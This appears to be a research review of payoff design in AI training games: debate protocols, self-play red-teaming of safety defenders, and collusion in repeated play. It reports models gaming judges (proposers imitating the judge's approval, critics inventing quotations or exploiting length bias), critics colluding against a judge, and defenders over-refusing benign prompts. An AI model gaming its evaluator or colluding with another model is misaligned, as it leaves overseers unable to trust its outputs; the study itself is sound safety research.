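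A verifier program computes a payoff V from the whole debate. The prover gets V and the estimator gets −V, so the game is zero-sum. Most of V comes from checks on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. If the prover says 70% is too low, it earns 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round, and it loses the same amount if it says 70% is too high. If the probabilities are consistent, the prover earns nothing on average, whichever it says.

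An estimator facing an obfuscated argument can therefore express uncertainty about where the error is. If one of 20 subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, the estimator gives each a 95% chance of being true. The prover can't pick a subclaim for which 95% is noticeably wrong, so it gains nothing by hiding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse this game using a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, in which the leader commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff once the follower has played a best response. The prover leads in this game. An honest prover can commit first because, under the theorem's conditions, it does well against any estimator, however powerful. The estimator has to go second because the proof constructs the estimator's strategy by repeatedly testing its probabilities against a particular prover. The order of play can matter here because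 each player commits to a single algorithm, whereas in a zero-sum game with mixed strategies it wouldn't affect the value.

The honest prover's guarantee also requires its argument to be stable. If each subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρ × ε, where the main theorem sets ρ = 1/2. An argument that needs all ten of its independent subclaims to be true fails this test. Lowering each subclaim's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, but stability allows a drop of only half a percentage point. An argument that needs only a majority of eleven independent subclaims passes, because the same change leaves less than one chance in a billion that the majority is wrong.

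A dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument, because the estimator's guarantee doesn't depend on stability. But the estimator may defeat a correct argument that is unstable. The designer can make arguments stable by using a vote across several pieces of evidence to decide each point, but this is safe only if the pieces are independent, and the protocol can't check that. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* argues that a prover could supply evidence that only looks independent, although its author notes that no specialist had checked the argument.

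If the conditions hold, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε at every approximate equilibrium of this kind. But the approximation must be extremely close. For a question n bits long, no player can be able to gain more than ε/(2n) by changing strategy. With ε = 0.01 and a million-bit question, training must come within five billionths of an equilibrium, on payoffs of up to about 1, to guarantee that the prover is right more than 96% of the time. Most of the payoff comes from the last round, where a human checks the estimate, and the reward for the right initial answer is only about 1/n.

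The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation also more than quadruples with each extra subclaim. With ten subclaims per step, this growth alone multiplies the bound by about a million. So although the theorem shows that good payoffs exist for this problem, it gives little reason to expect training to reach the equilibrium.

### A training run that learned almost nothing

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final subclaims. To imitate a leader and a follower, Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

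They report that the agents converged to degenerate play, either exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into uninformative debates. The smallest model's estimator was correct about 60% of the time and did not clearly improve. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave all of them a probability near 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and close to zero for the larger ones.

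Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way gradient training works, but their data support a weaker conclusion. In the main run, the prover's measured distance from its starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover had learned next to nothing. We therefore can't tell from its play where the incentives would have led a prover that did learn.

The experiment also didn't use the payoffs V and −V. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, and rewarded the prover partly for correct final answers. Both models could therefore do well in the same debate, for example if the prover supported a correct answer with obvious subclaims. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and don't present the result as refuting the theory.

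### Google DeepMind's training study

Earlier training experiments used the ordinary form of debate, in which each debater is assigned a side. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two debaters argued over a question with two possible answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this earlier work did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but found that their own training did. Because debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, these experiments could show whether debate helps a judge, but not whether the payoffs teach a model to give correct answers.

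Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind in August. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. As the proposer, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued against that solution. A weaker model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

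Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If a fraction r of the verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received r and the critic received 1 − r. Six favourable verdicts gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The payoffs always sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Because the payoffs are vote shares, neither player gains by taking risks to win a bare majority.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In the baseline, the same judge scored only the proposer's solution. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the true one, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve. The table gives peak accuracy on problems held out from training.

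| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Its lead of about two percentage points over the baseline is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues pooled the debate runs even though they used different word limits or prompts. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure also depends on a single run trained on true answers.

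After accuracy peaked in the baseline, it fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. The proposer had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. Stable accuracy matters more than a slightly higher maximum, because a designer who needs a judge for lack of true answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

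The critic's behaviour followed its payoffs rather than its instructions. The standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its payoff was 1 − r, so confirming a solution earned it almost nothing, and by late in training it rarely conceded. A different prompt that told it to argue against the solution led to the same behaviour. The trained critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problem.

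Instructions to mislead had equally little lasting effect. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak because correct solutions earned more reward.

They also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to catch lies. They matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycling. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure exploitability, because they didn't train a new critic to find the final proposer's weaknesses.

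Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for the truth instead of for winning, using the true answers and a proposer that was no longer being trained. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Its difficulty was in learning to persuade the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

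### Word limits and the constant sum

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. It had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. The verdict payoffs were constant-sum in those runs too. They gave the critic a reason to defeat the proposer, but that only helps the designer if the judge responds to good arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions on the players, debate training will by default produce models that exploit the judge.

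They fixed the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. A critic that exceeded its limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. Either player received −1 instead of its reward if its hidden reasoning had the wrong format. These penalties take reward from one player without giving it to the other, so the payoffs no longer always add to 1.

This departure probably matters very little. If the length penalty always outweighs the votes that extra words could win, a critic that responds optimally to each solution stays within the limit, where the payoffs still add to 1. The same is true of the format penalty if both players can reliably follow the format. With a smaller length penalty, the critic may sometimes gain by going over the limit. But if the penalties never exceed s, an equilibrium of the constant-sum part of the game is still an s-approximate equilibrium of the whole game,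 by the earlier argument for small side-payoffs.

The penalties also give the players almost no reason to go easy on each other, because each can avoid its own penalty without the other's help and gains nothing when the other avoids one. If both players instead lost reward whenever the judge found a debate confusing, the critic would have a reason to drop a valid but difficult objection, as in Kovařík's example.

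A word limit can also suppress valid objections because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues list this as a drawback of their method. When they weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic started bluffing within its own word limit, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply to the critique kept the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the proposer was then nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

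### Critics that exploit the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) did not limit the critic so tightly. They trained Qwen3-30B models on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in another the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. In both, the proposer's accuracy rose more than when it argued alone before the judge, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers. These results come from a single run of each version.

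In the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared more gradually with a stronger judge.

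The proposer's accuracy kept rising even though the judge rejected most of its correct solutions. This is partly because Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates for each problem and rewarded each proposal relative to the average of the eight. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still score above average, so training still favours them. A critic that lowers every proposal's payoff by the same amount doesn't change the proposer's incentives. But if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected correct and incorrect solutions equally often, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

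Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, whether or not it is, and the critic has the last word. They suggest having both players make their final statements at the same time, which would leave the payoffs unchanged. They also suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. Paying that penalty to the proposer would keep the game zero-sum, but the judge would then have to decide which critiques are spurious. The proposer would gain by persuading the judge that valid critiques are spurious.

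The two studies agree that the proposer can improve while the critic learns to manipulate, but they differ on whether the judge stays reliable. Kenton and colleagues used a tighter word limit, a more capable judge and harder problems than Wells and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the other study's problems were too easy for the models, which had nearly mastered them before training.

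### Debate without adversarial rewards

A critic can help a judge even if nobody rewards it for winning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), without training any models. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, so both could win. The researchers used five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, and compared the judge's verdicts with and without the critic. They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

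| Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a designer can compare the critic with the judge in the same way before training. If the critic is no better, changing its payoffs is unlikely to make it useful at the start.

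Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. No training took place, so the gains came from information the critic already had and would share. They don't show that a critic would stay helpful if training rewarded both players for agreeing, because that reward would give them an incentive to collude against the judge. The critic that Kenton and colleagues told to be an honest broker also often conceded at first, until training taught it not to.

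Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did no better than the baseline without a critic either when the critic didn't learn or when draws were allowed. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling many responses and keeping the best. According to Kenton and colleagues, that study found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

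These results may be compatible. Sampling finds only arguments that a model already sometimes produces, whereas long training can teach a proposer new tricks, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to evade it.

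## Setting the payoffs of attackers and defenders

In attacker-defender training, the developer usually wants to keep only the defender, and uses the attacker mainly to give it practice. The payoffs also have to keep the defender helpful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both roles. The model receives a request, which is harmful half the time and benign half the time, and rewrites it as the attacker. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. A classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. One part of the reward depends on harm and the other on refusal. If each part is worth 1 point, the defender's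 payoffs are:

| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | 2 | 0 |
| **Harmless answer** | 0 | 2 |
| **Harmful answer** | −2 | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of these payoffs. Both roles also earn a reward for following a required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign requests benign, so the payoffs don't add to exactly zero. But the defender can't influence the attacker's extra rewards, which depend only on the attacker's prompt, and the defender's format reward is constant once it reliably follows the format. From then on, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

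The paper's theorem that the defender answers every prompt safely at equilibrium uses a simpler reward. An unsafe answer gives the defender −1, a safe answer gives it between 0 and 1, and a refusal gives it exactly 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
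3. A defender that refused everything would get 0. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

Step 2 uses the zero-sum payoffs, because the attacker's payoff has to be highest when the defender's is lowest. It also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt and that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. "Safe" means only that the reward model rates the answer as safe.

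The main experiment started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. The table compares self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, and both methods also included training on ordinary conversations. The first two columns of figures show the share of adversarial prompts that the model answered harmfully on two benchmarks. The third shows the share of benign but suspicious-looking prompts that it answered.

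| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 47.8% | 99.2% |
| Official Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 22.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 43.2% | 25.1% | 89.4% |
| Trained by self-play | 24.0% | 13.8% | 80.6% |

Self-play made the defender safer but also made it refuse more benign prompts. A version without private reasoning gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks, but it answered only 47% of the benign prompts.

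Later runs on other models suggest that the safety gain doesn't come only from refusing more often. With Qwen2.5-14B, self-play without the conversation data reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74.2% to 24.7%, compared with 56.4% after training on fixed attacks, and the model still answered 95.2% of benign prompts. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9 to 21.4. Adding the conversation data restored that score to 36.6, but 41.9% of attacks then succeeded.

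These comparisons support training against an opponent that adapts. Attackers trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few kinds of attack, while attacks from self-play were 21.8% more diverse. But the experiments don't compare zero-sum payoffs with any others. After self-play without private reasoning, the official Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the theorem's perfect safety on WildJailbreak. It gave harmful answers to 0.9% of the attacks, but answered 45% of the benign prompts.

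### Always refusing at equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026) pointed out that the theorem's equilibria include a useless defender. Suppose the attacker can send either a malicious prompt, for which no answer earns more than 0, or a benign prompt, for which a helpful answer earns 1. The table shows the payoffs for a defender that always refuses and an ideal defender that refuses only malicious prompts.

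| | Always refuses | Ideal defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker sends malicious prompt** | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker sends benign prompt** | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker always sends malicious prompts, neither defender can do better than 0, and the attacker can't push either below 0. So both pairs are equilibria. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, which is 0 here, although La Malfa and colleagues describe these two as the extremes of the defender's payoff. The two defenders differ only in how they treat prompts that the attacker never sends, so they get the same reward.

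The objection applies to the theorem's reward but not to the one Self-RedTeam uses in training. With the training payoffs, a defender that always refuses gets 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones. The attacker would gain by sending benign prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them, so always refusing is not an equilibrium. The designer also makes half of the original requests benign and rewards the attacker for keeping them benign, which gives the defender practice on benign prompts. The excessive refusals in the experiments are therefore more likely to come from imperfect training, or from prompts that are hard to classify, than from an equilibrium in which the defender always refuses.

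The safety theorem can also fail on prompts that the attacker never sends, because language models randomise. Suppose a defender responds to a benign prompt with a helpful answer worth 1 with probability 60% and an unsafe answer worth −1 with probability 40%. Its average payoff is 0.2. The attacker prefers to send a malicious prompt, which gives the defender a payoff of 0, so it never sends the benign one. This can be a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would answer the benign prompt unsafely 40% of the time.

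*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) closes this gap with a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender's answer must be optimal for every possible prompt, as in backward induction, not just those the attacker sends. If refusing never earns less than 0, every answer the defender might give must then earn at least 0, which the paper defines as safe. The condition also rules out always refusing if a helpful answer would earn more.

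The stricter theorem doesn't require zero-sum payoffs. It depends only on the defender's rewards, so the designer could reward the attacker for anything without affecting the guarantee. The attacker's payoffs still matter in practice because they determine which prompts the defender trains on.

MAGIC keeps the safety rewards zero-sum and adds only a format reward for the attacker. It trains the attacker and defender as separate models, freezing one while it updates the other. Wen and colleagues alternate the updates this way to approximate the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which they say is generally intractable to compute exactly for large language models.

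### Sharing weights between opponents

La Malfa and colleagues also object that Self-RedTeam trains one set of weights for two opposing goals. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the defender's answer more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update does the reverse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes interfere with each other because both roles share the same weights. As a result, they say, the model learns to avoid attacks it can already resist instead of finding stronger ones, and both roles end up weak.

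Their equations don't prove this. The equations describe how a step that improves the defender's expected reward changes the attacker's, which depends on the inner product of the gradients of the two rewards. That inner product can never be positive, but only because the two rewards are exact opposites.

A more useful calculation separates the two kinds of text. Let d be the gradient for improving the defender's answers to the current prompts, and a the gradient for improving the attacker's prompts against the current answers. With shared weights, a small update moves the weights in the direction d + a. Apart from the learning rate, the two roles then improve by:

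- defender's answers: |d|² + d·a
- attacker's prompts: |a|² + d·a

With separate weights, the d·a terms disappear. Sharing weights therefore slows both roles if d·a is negative and helps both if it is positive. We can't tell the sign of d·a from the algebra alone.

There is some evidence that sharing weights weakens the attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets* reports that the attacker sometimes refused to write harmful prompts, and attributes this to the shared weights. The paper treats the refusals as a safety benefit, since the released model also contains the attacker. But an attacker that refuses gives the defender less practice.

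Opposite rewards cancel completely in one special case. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that solve small matrix games and considers GRPO, a training algorithm that compares a group of outputs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how much more or less likely the algorithm makes each output.

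Suppose a model writes two outputs, and the designer scores each one as both the first player and the second. If the first-player rewards are 0.6 and −0.2, the group contains four rewards: 0.6, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is about 0.45. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first output adjusted rewards of 1.34 and −1.34, and the second −0.45 and 0.45. Each output's adjusted rewards add to zero, so the update favours neither output. Nie and colleagues prove that this happens in every batch, whatever the rewards are. Only a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model can still change the weights.

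The theorem doesn't apply to Self-RedTeam. The attacker's prompt and the defender's answer are different texts, so making one more likely and the other less likely doesn't generally cancel out. Self-RedTeam also normalises the rewards for each role separately, which its developers found particularly important for good performance. Nie and colleagues say their result doesn't cover separate copies of a model or separate normalisation groups. A designer can therefore keep both zero-sum payoffs and shared weights and still avoid exact cancellation.

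### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the original model and training two adapters (small sets of additional weights), one active when the model attacks and the other when it defends. For Qwen2.5-14B, their largest adapter adds about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the model. They keep Self-RedTeam's rewards, so their fix does not address the always-refuse equilibrium that they criticise in the theorem.

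The separate adapters produced stronger attackers. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests and send them to the original Qwen model. At 3 billion parameters, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. At 7 billion, the rates were 24% and 9%.

The defenders did not improve as consistently. On seven measures of how well a model refuses harmful requests, the separate adapters beat Self-RedTeam as follows:

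| Model size | Adapters better | Self-RedTeam better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 2 | 5 | 0 |

A stronger attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a safer defender. The experiment also doesn't show that separating the roles caused the improvement in the smallest model, because Self-RedTeam changes all of the model's weights, while the adapters leave the original ones intact. The smallest model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% under Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with adapters, so full retraining may have damaged the model in other ways. Training one shared adapter for both roles would distinguish between these explanations.

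### Swapped rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) objects to the zero-sum payoffs themselves. The paper comes mainly from Meta and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. Its method, AdvGame, uses separate attacker and defender models. The defender should answer benign requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

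If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker gains from any bad answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. They expect that training would then not get close to the equilibrium and that the defender would not become robust.

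AdvGame instead rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests and complying with benign ones, and rewards the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and deflect benign ones. An attack that changes the original request's meaning always loses to one that preserves it. The table shows a simplified version in which each success is worth 1.

| Request | Answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
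|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | Complies | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Deflects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much from gibberish as from real compliance with a harmful request, while the AdvGame attacker gains nothing from gibberish. In this simplified version, the AdvGame payoffs add to 0 if the answer is gibberish and to 1 otherwise. Both players therefore have a reason to keep the answers readable, but among readable answers the game is constant-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

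The gibberish problem is more about training than equilibrium. The defender chooses its own words, so at an exact equilibrium it would write gibberish only if no other response scored higher. The problem also depends on how the designer scores gibberish. Self-RedTeam's classifier would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. On a benign prompt, the defender would then get the full 2 points, so the attacker would gain nothing. On a harmful prompt, the defender would get 0 instead of the 2 it earns for refusing, so the attacker would still benefit.

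Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has a unique equilibrium. The game penalizes each model for drifting from a reference model, which makes the model's objective strictly concave in its probabilities. For any prompt, the defender therefore has exactly one best distribution over answers, however often the attacker sends that prompt. Once the defender's strategy is fixed, the attacker also has exactly one best strategy. The argument doesn't depend on the swapped rewards, so it would also hold for zero-sum rewards.

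The proof also lets the defender's best answer depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, but in training the defender sees only the attacker's rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from different requests, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. The defender's problem then can't be solved separately from the attacker's, and the uniqueness proof no longer applies. Even if the equilibrium probabilities are unique, training the network's weights may not reach them.

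### Testing the choice of payoffs

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two models. The main version of AdvGame uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the judge picks the better of two answers. The table also includes a variant trained with GRPO, in which the judge scores each answer. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness, and higher scores are better.

| Model and training | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Benign prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
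|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 93.6% | 51.5 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 20.7 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

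The main version of AdvGame was safer than Self-RedTeam on both benchmarks and scored higher on Arena-Hard, but answered slightly fewer benign prompts. Two automated attack methods, tailored to each model, succeeded on 37% and 40% of test requests against Self-RedTeam's Qwen model, but on only 7% and 10% against AdvGame's. A third such method, which doesn't produce readable text, did about equally well against both.

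These gains can't be credited to the payoffs alone, because AdvGame also changes the weights, the judge and the training algorithm. The GRPO variant is the closest match to Self-RedTeam. For Qwen, it was only slightly safer than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and no better on Arena-Hard, so most of AdvGame's advantage on those two tests came from something other than the swapped rewards. The variant achieved more than half of AdvGame's improvement on WildJailbreak, but its separate weights and different judge could also have contributed. For Llama, the GRPO variant was extremely safe, partly because it refused more than half of the benign prompts.

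Other experiments by Paulus and colleagues changed one feature of the DPO version at a time, using Qwen:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

In the second row, the attacker learned only to follow the required format, so it had no reason to beat the defender. The defender still achieved 87% of the full method's improvement over the original model on WildJailbreak, and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Changing the judge hurt the results much more, as did generating the training text with the latest weights instead of a running average of the weights. Rewarding the attacker for success clearly helped, but the other design choices mattered more in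 this experiment.

A badly rewarded attacker could still be worse than an untrained one, as the gibberish argument predicts. To test this, a developer would keep AdvGame's judge, algorithm and two models, but make the attacker's preferences the reverse of the defender's. The developer could then count how often each attacker causes gibberish and train a new attacker against each finished defender.

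Both defenders would need to face the same prompts and the same judge, because published scores vary widely. The original Self-RedTeam paper reports that 33% or 48% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed against Qwen2.5-7B trained with Self-RedTeam, depending on whether training included ordinary conversations. Paulus and colleagues report 41%, and La Malfa and colleagues report 73%. Some of these differences are larger than the gains the papers attribute to their changes in method.

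## Finding shared payoffs and collusion between players

The rewards in real training games rarely add up to a fixed total. Format rewards and length penalties do little harm, because each player earns or loses them on its own. A shared side-payoff is more dangerous because it gives the players a reason to collude, that is, to raise their joint payoff in ways that undermine what the designer wanted from the contest.

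### The modified game in a single round

Suppose again that the author and the critic each receive an extra s whenever the critic accepts a bluff, so the author gets 1 + s and the critic gets −1 + s. As before, the critic wins 1 from the author by challenging a bluff and loses 1 to the author by challenging a careful answer, and both get 0 if the critic accepts a careful answer.

If s is below 2, the players randomise at equilibrium. Let b be the probability that the author bluffs. Challenging earns the critic 2b − 1 on average, and accepting earns it b × (s − 1). These are equal when b = 1/(3 − s). The same calculation for the author shows that the critic challenges with probability (1 + s)/(3 + s).

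| s | Author bluffs | Critic challenges | Rounds with an accepted bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 43% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 56% | 30% |
| Above 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The critic challenges more often as s rises towards 2, because accepted bluffs are worth more to the author and deterring them takes more challenges. More bluffs also get through, so a designer who counted challenges would wrongly think that the critic was becoming more diligent.

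Above s = 2, the critic accepts every answer. Accepting a bluff earns it s − 1, which is now more than the 1 it earns by challenging, and accepting a careful answer is always better than challenging it. The author therefore always bluffs, and the share of rounds with an accepted bluff jumps from 40% just below s = 2 to 100% above it.

### Repeated rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can do more damage with a smaller side-payoff. At s = 1.5, the author averages 5/9 and the critic 1/3 in the single-round equilibrium. Both would do better if the author always bluffed and the critic always accepted, with payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5. But in a single round the critic would challenge the bluff instead, because that would give it 1.

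A threat can hold the arrangement together. Suppose both players keep to it until one of them breaks it, and then play the single-round equilibrium forever. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a reward one round from now relative to the same reward today. The critic's options are worth:

- accept every bluff: 0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + … = 0.5/(1 − δ)
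- challenge now and face the threat: 1 + δ/3 + δ²/3 + … = 1 + δ/(3(1 − δ))

Accepting is at least as good when δ is 3/4 or more. The author needs no threat to keep bluffing, because bluffing is already its best response to a critic that accepts. If δ is the chance of another round, a δ of 3/4 means the game lasts only four rounds on average.

This arrangement fails when s is 1 or less, because the critic earns no more than it would at the single-round equilibrium. But the players can take turns. Suppose the author always bluffs, and the critic challenges every third bluff and accepts the rest. The author averages 1/3 + 2s/3 and the critic averages −1/3 + 2s/3, so each gets 2s/3 more than in the original zero-sum game. The single-round equilibrium gives the author only 2s/(3(3 + s)) more than the original game and the critic 2s/(3(3 − s)) more. Both amounts are smaller than 2s/3 for any s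 between 0 and 2, so both players gain by taking turns.

At s = 0, the same pattern gives the players payoffs of 1/3 and −1/3, the same as at equilibrium. No other pattern can help both players either, because whatever one gains the other loses.

The players need more patience when the side-payoff s is small. With the same threat as before, taking turns works if δ is at least about 0.88 at s = 0.5 (an average of about 9 rounds) and about 0.98 at s = 0.1 (about 45 rounds). For a small s, the original equilibrium strategies are still an approximate equilibrium, as shown earlier, but that doesn't rule out this other equilibrium, in which the author is never careful.

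The general result is the folk theorem. If some pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than the lowest its opponent can hold it to, then some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game gives the same average payoffs, as long as both players are patient enough. In a two-player zero-sum game, those lowest payoffs are the game's value and its negative, which add to zero. No pattern of play can give both players more, so the theorem adds no new equilibrium payoffs.

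The folk theorem shows which equilibria are possible, but not which one the players will reach. Playing the single-round equilibrium in every round is still one of them.

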